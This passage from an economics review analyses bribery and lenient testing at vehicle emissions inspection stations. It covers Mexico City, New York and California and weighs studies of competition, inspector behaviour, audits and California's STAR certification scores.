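which gives *c* of about 11 percent. The result is sensitive to the honest pass rate. If that was really one point lower, at 74.9 percent, the share of bribers rises to almost 15 percent.

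The honest rate also comes from other private stations, whereas in Hubbard's California study it came from state inspectors. Any leniency common to all of Mexico City's stations would not show up in the comparison. The gap of less than three points between these pass rates therefore does not show that Mexico City's inspectors were more honest than California's.

Her main estimate comes from a fuller model of each owner's decision. An owner could take an honest test, pay a bribe and be sure of passing, or skip the inspection and risk a fine. If the car failed an honest test, the owner faced the same three choices again. Retests were unlimited and every second attempt was free.

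In the model, the estimated bribe is 193 pesos and the owner's time is worth between 106 and 151 pesos a visit. If the time is worth 130 pesos, bribing straight away costs 498 pesos, made up of the 175-peso fee, the time and the bribe. An honest first test costs 305 pesos, and an owner whose car fails can return for the free retest and pay the bribe then, for another 323 pesos. Bribing at once is therefore cheaper on average only if the car has more than about a 60 percent chance of failing, since the chance of failing multiplied by 323 must exceed 193.

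Skipping the test was almost as attractive as bribing. The lowest fine was 850 pesos, but owners behaved as if it were only about 519 pesos, or 61 percent of that. They may have expected to pay it months later or to avoid it. The model also includes a random element for each decision, because a driver might be short of time that day or the station might have no suitable donor car.

Oliva inferred bribes, which she never observed, from expected failures that were missing from the records. Few recorded failures could mean that bribes were cheap, or that owners valued their time enough to pay to avoid a second visit. Owners who failed the first test got a free retest, but those who failed again had to pay another fee. They should therefore have been more willing to bribe on the second attempt, and the difference in failure rates between the two attempts helps to separate the price of a bribe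 from the value of owners' time.

She estimated the model on 17,659 vehicles from the second half of 2003 and found that 9.6 percent of their owners cheated. The bribe of 193 pesos was worth about $18, which she rounds to $20, and was within the range newspapers had reported. A simpler version of the model, which assumes that everyone who fails twice then pays a bribe, gave a cheating rate of 8 percent and a bribe of 231 pesos.

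Oliva describes 9.6 percent as a minimum. If owners of dirty cars sought out corrupt stations, the supposedly honest stations tested unusually clean cars, which made the honest pass rate look too high. The estimate rose to 14 percent when she took her benchmark from the second and third groups of stations, which should have suffered less from this problem but probably had some cheating. However, one sentence in the draft says that older and more heavily driven cars tended to go to the low-cheating stations, the opposite of the pattern her argument depends on. If that sentence is correct and the cars' unrecorded faults followed the same pattern, 9.6 percent could be too high.

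### Which owners the 9.6 percent describes

The abstract of the 2012 draft gives the 9.6 percent as a share of "old-car owners", but the abstract of the published version, Oliva's *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (2015), says only "car owners". The draft's method supports the narrower description, because the sample contained only cars too old to earn an exemption from the city's driving restrictions.

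Since 1989 the *Hoy No Circula* programme, roughly "no driving today", had kept each car off the road one weekday a week. From 1997, cars of model year 1993 or later were exempt if they met a stricter emission standard. Owners of older cars needed only an ordinary pass, so the model could represent their test as simply pass or fail.

Owners of newer cars had a different reason to bribe: to gain an extra day's driving. Oliva left their decisions for future work, so we can't assume they cheated at the same rate. They were less likely to fail the ordinary test, but they may have been willing to pay more for the better certificate. The finding about 63 stations, by contrast, comes from test records for the whole fleet.

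### Would ending bribery have cleaned the air?

Stopping bribes would not by itself have made many owners repair their cars. In the model, when bribes became so expensive that nobody paid them, only 0.4 percent of owners chose maintenance. Most took the test honestly without repairing the car first, because they could cheaply retake it until the car passed.

The records suggest that owners were already doing this. About 80 percent of retests took place on the same day as the failed test, which left almost no time for repairs. By comparing these with later retests, Oliva estimated that at most about 1.5 to 2 percent of retested cars had been repaired since failing. The estimate excludes cars serviced before the first test, but it suggests that a failure rarely led to a repair.

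She therefore simulated a broader reform that charged 175 pesos for every retest, raised the minimum fine to 1,800 pesos and tightened enforcement until a bribe cost 700 pesos. About 4 percent of owners of older cars then chose maintenance. According to the draft, this would avoid 1,443 tons of pollution, or roughly half a day of the city's vehicle emissions, and save about four lives a year. She valued the reduction in deaths at $1.5 million and estimated the additional cost to car owners at $3.7 million.

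On those figures the reform does not look worthwhile, but about $2.2 million of the owners' cost was retest fees paid to stations, which are a transfer from drivers to businesses and not a loss to society. The remaining $1.5 million, mostly for wasted time, is about equal to the health benefit, which excludes nonfatal illness. However, the draft's conclusion describes the $3.7 million as the cost of one inspection cycle, and there are two cycles a year, while the benefit is annual. If that description is right, the annual cost is twice as large, and the reform does not look worthwhile even after subtracting the fees.

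The published abstract gives a much larger reduction of 3,708 tons, still "at a high cost for vehicle owners". The draft's dollar figures apply to its own estimate of 1,443 tons, not to the later one. In both versions, the reform makes inspection more expensive for everyone in order to change the behaviour of a few owners. That is an objection to the reform as a way to cut emissions, and it does not show that fraudulent certificates are harmless.

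### What the study leaves open about competition

Mexico City had 80 stations, and most of them apparently cheated, but Oliva did not test whether competition between stations caused the bribery. She assumed that they competed perfectly on bribes, because there were many of them and they all offered much the same service. In her model, every owner faces the same bribe, and no single owner or station can change it.

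She did not compare stations with many neighbours to stations with few, or look at what happened when a new station opened. Very few new stations opened, because the city had granted hardly any new licences since 1997. With only one operator, the city might have had less bribery, because drivers could not threaten to go elsewhere. Bribery might equally have been just as common but at a higher price, because drivers could not shop around for a cheaper bribe.

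The study also does not establish how the stations benefited. The bribe went to a technician, and the station's owner might have shared in it, tolerated it because it brought in customers, or known nothing about it. Only about 1 percent of drivers changed stations after failing, but this is weak evidence of loyalty because a driver who left lost the free retest.

Separating testing from repair was not enough to prevent fraud in Mexico City. The stations sold no repairs and had no reason to protect a mechanic's reputation, but technicians at most of them still appear to have recorded clean exhaust readings for dirty cars.

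### Cameras, the 2016 crackdown and what followed

The city increased its surveillance in the decade after Oliva's data. In 2013 it opened a centre that monitored 81 stations remotely through 1,924 cameras. Officials also posed as ordinary drivers to catch stations cheating. The city had fewer resources for visiting stations in person. An official told Ugalde in 2012 that the city's environmental inspectorate had 23 inspectors, only 14 of them qualified for fieldwork, and that until 2011 it had just two vehicles in good condition for inspections.

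Ugalde reports that the cameras helped officials find a technician with a device that could interfere with the test equipment, and that they exposed stations recording one vehicle's results under another vehicle's name. These stations were using the donor-car method again, more than ten years after the records that Oliva studied.

Bribes had not become much more expensive either. Ugalde puts the rate in 2016 at 100 to 300 pesos, often paid through brokers, or *coyotes*, who waited near the stations. This range includes the 193 pesos that Oliva estimated for 2003, despite 13 years of inflation. If cameras had made cheating much riskier, technicians would presumably have charged more for it. The two figures come from different kinds of evidence, so the comparison is rough.

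A clean reading had probably also become more valuable. In 2014 the authorities stopped giving cars more than eight years old the certificate that allowed daily driving. In 2015 Mexico's Supreme Court ruled that restricting cars by age rather than emissions violated their owners' rights. Owners of older cars could then get the certificate if their test results were good enough, which gave them a new reason to buy a clean reading.

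In March 2016 severe smog led the authorities to keep every car off the road at least one day a week. That June, officials announced that stations would test most cars through their on-board computers. NDTV's *Mexico Adopts New Computer-Based Smog Checks* (2016) reported that inspectors had been switching cars and results to help dirty vehicles pass, and that officials had been unable to stop them. The new tests began on 1 July. The city also set up a telephone line for complaints, and the federal environmental prosecutor gained powers to enforce the new emergency standard.

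Enforcement against stations was severe by then. The city comptroller said that in the first half of 2016 officials closed 37 of the 63 operating stations, as well as 31 individual test lanes. The closures were for various irregularities and rule violations, so they should not be read as 37 proven cases of bribery. Newspapers reported different numbers of closures.

By December the number of low-emission certificates had fallen by 47 percent, and about 700,000 of the area's 5.8 million vehicles had failed, according to El Universal (2016). The newspaper gives the failure rate as 18 percent, but its own figures work out to 12 percent. A fall in certificates would be expected if many of the earlier ones had been fraudulent, but a stricter test, honestly run, would also have reduced the number. The test, the standards and the enforcement had all changed within a few months, so the totals alone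 can't separate these effects.

Bribery continued under the new rules, at least in the State of Mexico. In May 2017, 200 pesos would still guarantee a pass there, according to the headline of an article in the news outlet *Animal Político* that Ugalde cites. The Federal District's old licences expired at the end of that year, 22 years after the first tender, and a new system replaced them in 2018.

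Twelve residents sued the city after it moved to on-board diagnostic (OBD) tests, according to Mexico News Daily, in a case that named the mayor at the time, Claudia Sheinbaum. The city replied that federal law required only the OBD test for vehicles made after 2006. An OBD test doesn't sample exhaust, so a technician can't use exhaust from a cleaner car, but he can still connect a different car to the test equipment. American regulators now screen their data for signs of such substitutions.

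More recent roadside measurements raise doubts that enforcement is equally strict across the metropolitan area. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2024) found that older passenger cars registered in the State of Mexico had higher emissions than those registered in Mexico City, although both were subject to the same inspection requirements. State of Mexico cars from model years 1994 to 2005 made up 7 percent of the sample but produced 25 to 42 percent of total emissions, depending on the pollutant. The difference does not prove fraud, because their owners may drive them harder or have less money for maintenance. The ICCT suggested that the authorities check whether both jurisdictions run inspections the same way, and called for more transparency about test results. If the authorities released each station's individual tailpipe readings in sequence, outside researchers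 could look for donor cars in both jurisdictions.

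## Nearby competitors and leniency in New York

Oliva could not test whether competition caused bribery in Mexico City, because hardly any new stations opened there. New York State offered a better opportunity because some of its stations had no competitor close by and others had a dozen or more within a few blocks. Bennett and colleagues obtained records of 28 million OBD tests that 11,423 licensed stations performed between 2007 and 2010. They found that stations with more competitors nearby passed slightly more cars.

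Earlier research on leniency had used tailpipe tests. New York extended its OBD tests from upstate to the New York City area in 2005, according to the New York Department of Environmental Conservation. Regulators told Bennett and colleagues that adopting OBD, which leaves little to the inspector's judgment, was one of the EPA's main conditions for letting Missouri hand its testing over to private garages.

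### Competing without prices

New York fixed the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station could not attract drivers by charging less. Economists expect firms that can't compete on price to compete on quality instead. A shorter queue or a cleaner waiting room might win some customers, but drivers most want to pass the emissions test, because passing saves them a repair bill.

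The fee was also small compared with a loyal customer's repair business. Bennett and colleagues cite figures suggesting that the owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee might be worth $1,100 a year in gross margin to a garage that earned $11 for the inspection. Passing an old car also kept it on the road, and it would need more repairs than the newer car that might replace it.

As in California, stations lost customers by failing their cars. A failed test made an owner 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year. Some of these owners may have scrapped or sold the car rather than taken it to a competitor. But owners were less likely to return where more stations were nearby, which suggests that some did switch to competitors.

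Hubbard's Californian stations set their own fees and still helped cars pass, so stations can be lenient without fixed prices. The New York study can't show whether free pricing would have reduced leniency, because the state fixed the price at every station. The closest it came to a test was comparing stations on either side of the border between the two price zones. The effect of competition did not clearly differ between the two sides. This suggests that the size of the fee mattered little, but it doesn't show what stations would do if they could set the fee themselves.

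### One more station within two blocks

Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Almost half of the stations had none, and one had 20. The average test took place at a station with 1.6 competitors. Their main estimate comes from an equation that, in simplified form, is

probability of passing = β × number of competitors within 0.2 miles + the effects of the car's model, age and mileage + the effects of the area and year + chance

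Here β is the difference in the pass rate associated with one more competitor. It is 0.072 percentage points without adjusting for the cars or the area, and 0.089 points with all the adjustments. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the adjusted figure could be from about 0.04 to 0.14 points.

About 7,000 of every 100,000 tests ended in a failure. One more competitor would turn between 70 and 90 of those failures into passes, or roughly one in 100. Bennett and colleagues describe this as one in every 100 cars that should fail. The true share is probably a little lower, because if stations were already passing some faulty cars, more than 7,000 should have failed.

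On the same estimate, about 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no station had had a competitor within 0.2 miles. That would have added about 2 percent to the nearly two million failures in that period.

Bennett and colleagues argue that the extra pollution was still large, equivalent to adding a million cars. They cite roadside measurements in which the dirtiest 1 percent of cars produced 20 percent of all emissions, and assume that each wrongly passed car pollutes 20 times as much as an average one. Even on that assumption, 39,000 cars would pollute as much as 780,000 average ones, not a million. The passes were also spread over four years of annual tests, so only about 10,000 of these cars would have been on the road at a time, equivalent to 200,000 average ones.

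The assumption looks too high, because about 7 percent of cars fail and they can't all be among the dirtiest 1 percent. In the same measurements, the dirtiest 5 percent of cars produced half of all emissions, so their emissions per car were ten times the overall average. An OBD system can also detect a fault before it becomes severe.

The first competitor may matter more than later ones. When Bennett and colleagues let the effect vary with the number of competitors, the first competitor raised the pass rate by about three times as much as the main estimate, and the pass rate kept rising up to the sixth. They contrast this with an earlier finding by the economists Bresnahan and Reiss that additional firms had almost no effect on competition once a market had three to five. But the curve Bennett and colleagues fitted has to turn down somewhere, so the peak at six should not be taken literally,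 and the data were consistent with a straight line.

Competition seems to have reduced the number of strict stations more than it increased the number of very lenient ones. Of the stations with no competitor within 0.2 miles, 10.9 percent were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1 percent of those with at least one. The difference was smaller for the most lenient tenth, which included 9.6 percent of stations with no nearby competitor and 10.4 percent of the others, and it could have been due to chance.

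### Code clearing and clean scanning

A car's OBD computer runs self-tests on the road, and each one has a readiness monitor, a flag that shows whether the test has finished. In "code clearing", a mechanic erases the stored fault codes with a scan tool or by disconnecting the battery. This turns off the warning light, but it also resets the monitors to "not ready". An inspector who connects the test equipment straight away will see that the self-tests have not finished.

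The method works because the self-tests, called monitors, finish at different times and the rules do not require all of them. New York allowed two unfinished monitors on cars of model years 1996 to 2000 and one on newer cars. After a mechanic clears the codes, enough monitors may therefore finish for the car to pass before the one that would find the fault has run.

Suppose a 1998 car with a worn catalytic converter has five monitors. The mechanic clears the codes, and the owner drives the car until three monitors have finished their self-tests but the catalyst monitor has not. The car now passes, and the warning light may come back on the following week. A 2002 car in the same condition would fail, because four of its five monitors would have to be ready.

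Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, cleared the codes on failing cars to measure how much the allowance for unfinished monitors matters. Bennett and colleagues report that half of the cars could pass when the rules allowed two unfinished monitors, and that allowing only one halved the opportunity to pass.

A monitor can be unfinished without any cheating, because mechanics also clear codes during honest repairs and a dead battery can erase them. Some monitors also need a lot of driving or particular conditions to finish, according to the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *New OBD readiness monitor regulations explained*. The bureau had long made exceptions for these monitors, and it acknowledges that this let some cars pass with faulty emission controls. Rules that took effect in October 2025 require every monitor that can feasibly finish to do so, but the bureau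 is keeping its old pass criteria while it collects data.

Some vehicles also store permanent fault codes. The California Air Resources Board tells truck operators that they can clear these codes only by fixing the fault, not by using a scan tool or disconnecting the battery.

"Clean scanning" is the OBD version of Mexico City's donor-car method. The inspector connects the test equipment to a healthy car instead of the faulty one. Bennett and colleagues say the healthy car must be the same make and model, which makes this harder than borrowing another car's exhaust. Even so, inspectors in Atlanta used clean scanning to pass 1,400 faulty cars in five months. One defence is to check that the data fit the car. The California Code of Regulations lists OBD data that are "inappropriate for the vehicle being tested" among its grounds for failure.

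Some New York inspectors allegedly sold clean scans. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported charges against people at four stations after an undercover investigation. They had allegedly asked for between $60 and $100, when a legal inspection cost $37. Bennett and colleagues nevertheless thought such bribes were relatively rare and that most leniency was a way to keep customers.

### Where pass rates rose with competition

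If stations are lenient because they compete for customers, competition should raise pass rates only where a station can win or keep a customer by helping his car pass. Bennett and colleagues tested this by estimating the effect of competition separately for different stations and cars. The figures below are based on their estimates.

| Stations or cars | Difference in pass rate with each additional competitor (percentage points) |
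|---|---:|
| All tests | +0.089 |
| Stations open to the public | +0.085 |
| Stations testing only their own fleets | −0.82 |
| Cars of model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.254 |
| Cars of model year 2001 or later | −0.003 |
| Established stations | +0.073 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.293 |
| Ordinary makes | +0.107 |
| Luxury makes | −0.062 (not clearly different from zero) |

The whole effect comes from cars built before model year 2001, which accounted for about a third of the tests. This fits code clearing, because the rules allowed those cars one more unfinished monitor than newer cars. This allowance affected results, since pass rates rose with every model year except 2001, where they dropped sharply.

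But the estimate compares all the cars on either side of the 2001 line, not just those closest to it. The older cars fail more often and fewer of them are still under warranty, so their owners would have more use for a lenient station whatever method it used. These differences alone would probably make the effect smaller among newer cars but not remove it, so the result still favours code clearing. Comparing only the 2000 and 2001 model years, which are almost the same age, would have been more convincing.

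Another test used 442 fleet stations at police departments, universities, utilities and similar bodies. They inspected only their own organisation's vehicles, so they had no outside customers to lose. The fleet stations in crowded areas did not become more lenient, though they might have if inspectors were simply learning tricks from their neighbours.

Bennett and colleagues treat the fleet-station result as no response to nearby competitors, but pass rates at those stations were about 0.8 percentage points lower for each additional station nearby. Something about crowded areas other than competition therefore seems to affect test results. For example, city driving may wear out vans and police cars faster. If it also wears out private cars faster, it would lower their pass rates and hide some of the increase caused by competition.

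Fleet stations with no neighbours also passed similar vehicles 4.3 percentage points less often than public stations did. This may be partly because fleet vehicles are used more heavily, or because organisations that depend on them want to find faults early. But the gap is almost 50 times the effect of one more competitor. If even part of it reflects leniency at public stations, having customers at all affects leniency more than the number of competitors within two blocks does.

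New stations had a particularly strong reason to win customers, since about 40 percent of them stopped inspecting within a year and another 34 percent in the second year. Fixed prices prevented them from offering introductory discounts. With each additional competitor, the pass rate rose by 0.073 points at established stations and by 0.293 points at new ones, about four times as much. The paper's text reports the 0.220-point difference beside the 0.073 without adding them, so readers can easily mistake the new stations' response for one only three times as strong.

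In most places, new stations were stricter than established ones, although Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations lead a "race to the bottom". With no competitor nearby, new stations' pass rate was 0.96 points lower. The gap narrowed by 0.220 points with each competitor, so a new station would need five competitors before it passed a larger share of cars than an established station in the same position. Only about 6 percent of all stations had that many. New stations may look strict because they have few regular customers and so test more cars that have failed elsewhere.

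Competition had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, which the study defined as 19 makes from Acura to Volvo. Their owners were less likely than others to change stations when alternatives were nearby. Bennett and colleagues suggest that these owners value their time more and would not consider the cheaper garages. They may also mind a repair bill less. In either case, a station would gain little by being lenient with them.

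### Inspectors who change employer

Stations in New York paid inspectors almost entirely by the hour, so a returning customer was worth more to the station than to the inspector. Bennett and colleagues therefore think leniency is mainly the station's decision. As evidence, they cite *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008), which followed inspectors from one employer to another.

Pierce and Snyder used more than three million tests from 2003 and 2004 in the urban areas of a large northern state. The data included 1,104 inspectors who had worked at more than one station. For each of these inspectors, Pierce and Snyder measured a station's leniency from his colleagues' results there, adjusted for the cars they tested. They then compared each inspector's own results across stations to see whether he passed more cars where his colleagues did.

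When an inspector moved to a station with a pass rate ten percentage points higher, his own pass rate rose by about two points. A different statistical method put the rise at 1 to 1.5 points. The change seems to have been almost immediate, since his colleagues' habits affected him as much in his first month as later.

Inspectors therefore adopted only about a fifth of the difference between stations. This is evidence that the employer matters, but it also suggests that inspectors keep most of their habits when they move. Bennett and colleagues need stronger evidence to support the view that leniency is mainly the station's decision.

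The employer's true influence could be larger, because many stations were too small for their leniency to be measured accurately, and such errors make a station's influence look weaker than it is. On an average day a station had only 1.6 inspectors at work, so the "other inspectors" might be one person. Inspectors at stations that did more than 1,000 tests in the two years adopted about 40 percent of the difference, compared with 12 percent at smaller stations. Pierce and Snyder suggest that large stations have firmer rules or closer supervision, but more accurate measurement may explain some of this gap.

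Inspectors who did more than 1,000 tests adopted only about 10 percent of the difference, compared with 36 percent for the rest. Chains appeared to influence their inspectors more than independent garages did, but this result could have been due to chance. An inspector's pass rate was about one percentage point lower at a chain, which agrees with Hubbard's finding that chains were stricter.

An immediate change does not prove that the new employer asked for it. If a station's customers have worse cars in ways the records don't show, any inspector who starts there will fail more of them from the first day. Differences in equipment would have the same effect. Pierce and Snyder tried to allow for equipment differences by comparing carbon monoxide readings from cars built after 2001, which almost always passed and so gave inspectors little reason to cheat. They also acknowledge that inspectors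 choose where to work, and that without an experiment they can't be certain what caused the change.

### What else could explain the difference?

Stations choose where to open, so those with many neighbours may differ from isolated ones in ways that have nothing to do with competition. Bennett and colleagues therefore accept that their results are not definitive evidence of cause and effect. The problem is serious because the effect is only nine extra passes in every 10,000 tests, which could come from a slight difference in how well people look after their cars.

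The adjustments may not remove such differences. Bennett and colleagues compared stations within the same three-digit postal code, which can cover a large area, and had no information about the cars' owners. The estimate rose from 0.072 to 0.122 points when they adjusted only for area and mileage, then fell to 0.089 when they also adjusted for the year of the test and the car's age and model. Adjusting for income or maintenance might have changed it again.

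Better maintenance near clusters of stations could explain why the effect appears only in older cars, since maintenance matters most for them. The estimate could instead be too low, because areas with several stations make it easiest for owners who expect their cars to fail to seek out a lenient one.

The result did not depend on the choice of two blocks. Pass rates also rose with the number of stations within any distance from 0.1 to 1 mile, and within 30 seconds to two minutes by car. The effect was weaker at longer distances, as expected if distant stations compete less, but neighbourhood differences could produce much the same pattern.

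The main estimates compare different stations in the same area. Following the same station before and after a competitor opened nearby would have been more informative, because it would remove the effect of any permanent difference between locations. About 2,000 stations opened during the study and more than 2,200 stopped inspecting, so there should have been many such cases.

Isolated stations might also have failed more cars because they were busy. With no competitor, a garage could employ few staff and let customers wait, which would leave its mechanics less time to help cars pass. Bennett and colleagues doubt this explanation because a mechanic can clear codes quickly and have the customer come back another day.

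Competition might also encourage stations to give legitimate help. New York's current inspection programme, NYVIP3, offers a ten-day extension to some drivers whose cars fail only because their readiness monitors are not ready. An inspector could check the monitors before the official test and tell the driver to come back after more driving, which would prevent such failures without passing faulty cars. But this advice should help newer cars at least as much as older ones, since newer cars are allowed only one unfinished monitor, and competition did not raise their pass rate.

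Honest repairs before the test fit the pattern better, because older cars need more repairs. A garage with competitors nearby might replace a cracked hose before testing a car, while an isolated garage might test the car as it arrived. The test results alone don't show whether a mechanic fixed a fault or just erased its code. Bennett and colleagues therefore have good evidence that pass rates were higher where stations had more competitors, but weaker evidence that fraud accounts for all of the difference.

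Leniency may still have been widespread in New York, even though competition had only a small effect. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when the state tightened its limits for tailpipe tests. As soon as the new limits took effect, more than half of the vehicles they put at risk of failing still passed. The number of readings also dropped abruptly at the legal limit, which should not happen if the readings are honest. Owners could have made some repairs in anticipation, but repairs are unlikely to explain so sudden a change.

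Leniency can be common even if one more nearby competitor makes little difference. Bennett and colleagues note that drivers would travel much farther than 0.2 miles for a better result, so the comparison, as with Hubbard's postal codes, is mostly between stations with some competition and stations with more. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) conclude in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, a later version of their Chilean study, that misreporting begins as soon as a market has any competition. If the same is true in New York, this comparison would miss most of the effect.

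## Audits, data checks and test-only stations in the United States

A state that wants stricter inspections can make leniency riskier or less profitable for stations. American states have tried both while keeping private stations and letting drivers choose among them. They send undercover cars, cancel licences, collect test results by computer, bar some stations from doing repairs, and allow only stations with good records to test the cars most likely to fail. California has done all of these.

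### Undercover cars and lost licences

In a covert audit, an official poses as a customer and brings in a car with a planted fault. If the inspector passes it, the state can punish the station or take away its licence. Whether this deters a station depends on how likely it is to be caught and how much it would lose. Suppose leniency brings a station $20,000 a year in extra profit, and losing its licence would cost it $200,000. Leniency is then profitable on average if the chance of losing the licence is below 10 percent a year.

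The average risk in New York was much lower than that. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits and imposed 66 revocations and 109 suspensions. These penalties reached at most about 2 percent of the stations then open. Frequent cheats presumably ran a higher risk, because auditors can return to stations they suspect.

Salt Lake City ran a covert audit in 2001, and California still uses covert audits. Covert auditors are strangers to the stations they visit, so a station that is lenient only with customers it knows could pass every audit. Stations in Fresno, for example, may have favoured their regular customers.

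Stations that officials catch can have issued large numbers of false passes. *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring* (Pierce and Toffel, 2013) refers to a February 2010 announcement that New York State had cited 40 stations for falsifying more than 20,000 inspections, an average of at least 500 each. It also refers to licence suspensions at six Massachusetts stations in 2009 and criminal charges against Los Angeles stations in 2010. In 2011, federal prosecutors announced guilty pleas by emissions inspectors in Atlanta, where inspectors had clean-scanned 1,400 faulty cars. These cases are good evidence that fraud happened, but they don't show whether punishing it made other stations stricter.

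### Sending every result to the state

A 1994 reform in California created a system that automatically sends each test result to the Bureau of Automotive Repair. Officials can search this database for patterns across all of a station's work, including work from years ago, whereas an undercover car checks only one visit. An inspector could help a car by aborting a test that was going badly, so the bureau counts aborted tests. On the bureau's report card for one inspector, the limit was 3.66 percent of tests, or 1.25 times the state average of 2.93 percent.

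Sending test results automatically prevents inspectors from hiding them, but it can't ensure that they came from the right car. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) still lists "clean plugging", its name for clean scanning, among the most common frauds. Instead of a second car, some inspectors use a simulator, a device that generates passing data. With older cars, they can feed the analyser a substitute gas or run the fuel-vapour test on a separate tank. Some drivers avoid the inspection by falsely telling the motor vehicle department that the car is registered in an exempt area or no longer runs on petrol or diesel.

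Strange records can also have innocent causes. Knittel and Sandler found a 1986 Volvo estate car with more than 600 inspections between January 1996 and March 1998. They concluded that it probably belonged to a technician who was using it to test the new data transmission system.

### Taking repairs away from the tester

The same reform followed the EPA's advice to separate testing from repair. In the most polluted areas, California began to "direct" three groups of cars to test-only stations: those a statistical model classified as likely high emitters, those that had failed a test by emitting at least twice the legal limit of a pollutant, and a random 2 percent of the rest. Drivers of directed cars could choose among the test-only stations, so the stations still had to compete for them.

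Roadside tests in 2008 gave little support to the policy of directing cars to test-only stations. Many cars that had passed at a station failed at the roadside, and *Technology and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Programs Over Time* (Sanders and Sandler, 2018) reports that this was equally common whether or not the station did repairs. About half of the cars that failed at the roadside had also failed their first official test, then passed a retest. Either someone had manipulated the retest or the repair had not lasted. Directed cars were already more likely to be faulty, so the equal rates could hide some advantage for test-only stations, but they give no sign of a large one.

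The state's latest figures also don't suggest that garages with repair businesses are more lenient. Among stations certified to test directed cars in 2025, test-only stations failed 8.1 percent of cars on the equipment for newer vehicles and test-and-repair stations failed 8.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025). On the equipment for older vehicles, the rates were 17.6 and 20.1 percent. These rates don't adjust for the condition of the cars. Some garages may also fail sound cars to sell repairs, which would hide leniency towards other cars.

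### Reserving cars for stations with good records

After the roadside tests, the legislature ordered a system that would judge stations by their results instead of by whether they did repairs. That system, STAR, began in January 2013. Certification is voluntary and open to both kinds of station, but only STAR stations may test directed cars. These now include most cars of model year 1999 or older, and newer cars that the state expects to fail.

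STAR gives a station a commercial reason to be strict. In 2025 directed cars, which must be tested at STAR stations, accounted for about 3.8 million first tests, a third of the total. The rule is hard to evade, since stations outside STAR issued only five certificates to these cars on a first test. STAR stations made up 49 percent of licensed stations but did 83 percent of first tests. They averaged about 2,600 each, compared with about 560 at other private stations, although busy stations may have been more likely to join.

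The programme also gives the state a penalty short of closing a business. According to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *STAR Program FAQ*, certain citations can lead to suspension from STAR. A suspended station loses the cars that the state directs to STAR stations but can still test others, so officials may be more willing to suspend a station than to revoke its licence.

To judge a station's results, the state first has to allow for the cars it tests. It does this with the similar-vehicle failure rate (SVFR), which Sanders and Sandler define as

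SVFR = the station's failure rate on first tests ÷ the failure rate expected for the same cars

Cars count as similar if they share a make, model, year, engine size, transmission and body style. The expected rate also allows for mileage and the time since the last inspection. Suppose a station tests 200 cars in a quarter:

| Kind of car | Cars tested | Statewide failure rate | Expected failures |
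|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 saloon | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 2005 pickup | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| 1998 saloon | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 9.5% | 19 |

If the station fails 12 cars, its failure rate is 6 percent and its SVFR is 0.63 (6 ÷ 9.5). That is below the 0.75 that Sanders and Sandler use as the minimum for STAR. But the station would meet the standard on the bureau's report card, which was 4.72 percent, half the state average of 9.43 percent. The inspector on the card had failed 15.09 percent, well above that standard.

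A standard of half the average allows a lot of leniency, especially since the average comes from what stations report. If every station in California passed half of its faulty cars, the expected failure rate would also fall by half, and every station would look normal. The measure can therefore find only stations that are more lenient than the rest.

It also has no upper limit. Sanders and Sandler point out that a very high rate may mean a garage is cheating its customers. The bureau has removed one small incentive to fail cars needlessly. If a car's only fault is a leaking fuel cap, the inspector can replace the cap during the test and pass the car, which still counts as a failure in the SVFR.

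### Checking the same cars two years later

A station could meet the SVFR standard by failing sound cars and passing faulty ones. STAR's other main measure, the follow-up pass rate (FPR), makes this harder by checking how the cars a station passed do at their next inspection, wherever that takes place. Sanders and Sandler describe the score, which is not a percentage of cars despite its name, as roughly the probability that an average station would, by chance, see at least as many of its cars fail. It runs from zero to one, and a station needs at least 0.40 to join STAR.

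Suppose a station passed 200 cars two years ago and 21 of them now fail, compared with the 20 expected from the 10 percent failure rate of similar cars. An average station would do that badly or worse about 41 percent of the time, so the station scores 0.41 and qualifies. A station with 42 failures among 400 cars has the same failure rate, but it scores about 0.37 and does not qualify, because the larger sample is slightly stronger evidence that it is worse than average.

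Under this definition, a perfectly average station has about a 40 percent chance of scoring below 0.40, so the threshold excludes some honest stations through bad luck. In 2025, 29 percent of the stations with a score scored below 0.40.

Individual inspectors receive scores too. A new station has no history, but it can qualify by hiring an inspector with a score of at least 0.40. A good score therefore helps inspectors find work, which may make them more willing to resist an employer who wants failing cars passed.

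The score's weakness is that it describes what a station was doing two or three years earlier, because most cars are inspected every two years. Sanders and Sandler calculated scores for the years before STAR existed, when no station could have been trying to improve them. Cars that had passed on the first attempt at high-scoring stations had higher carbon monoxide readings at their next inspection, the opposite of what the score should predict. For cars that had needed a retest, the score made almost no difference to the next reading.

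They blame the delay, but repeat customers could also contribute. If a customer takes a faulty car back to the same lenient station every two years, the car passes each time and improves the station's score.

When Sanders and Sandler instead rated stations by how the cars they were currently passing did two years later, higher scores were associated with lower emissions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratings and the emissions readings came from the same later inspections. A regulator also could not use the rating to certify stations, since it depends on results that would not be available for two years.

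They also found that about 36 percent of cars that failed their first test eventually passed at a different station, which on average had a slightly lower rating than the first. The drop was larger for cars that needed three or more tests. Some drivers may have tried an honest repair first and looked for an easier station when it didn't work.

### Are STAR stations stricter?

STAR stations fail a larger share of cars than other private stations, partly because the cars they test are in worse condition. In 2025, 9.3 percent of first tests at STAR stations ended without a certificate, compared with 6.7 percent at other private stations. Among cars that the state had not directed to STAR stations, the figures were 7.7 and 6.5 percent. Excluding directed cars thus removes more than half of the difference, and differences in the age of the remaining cars could explain some of the rest.

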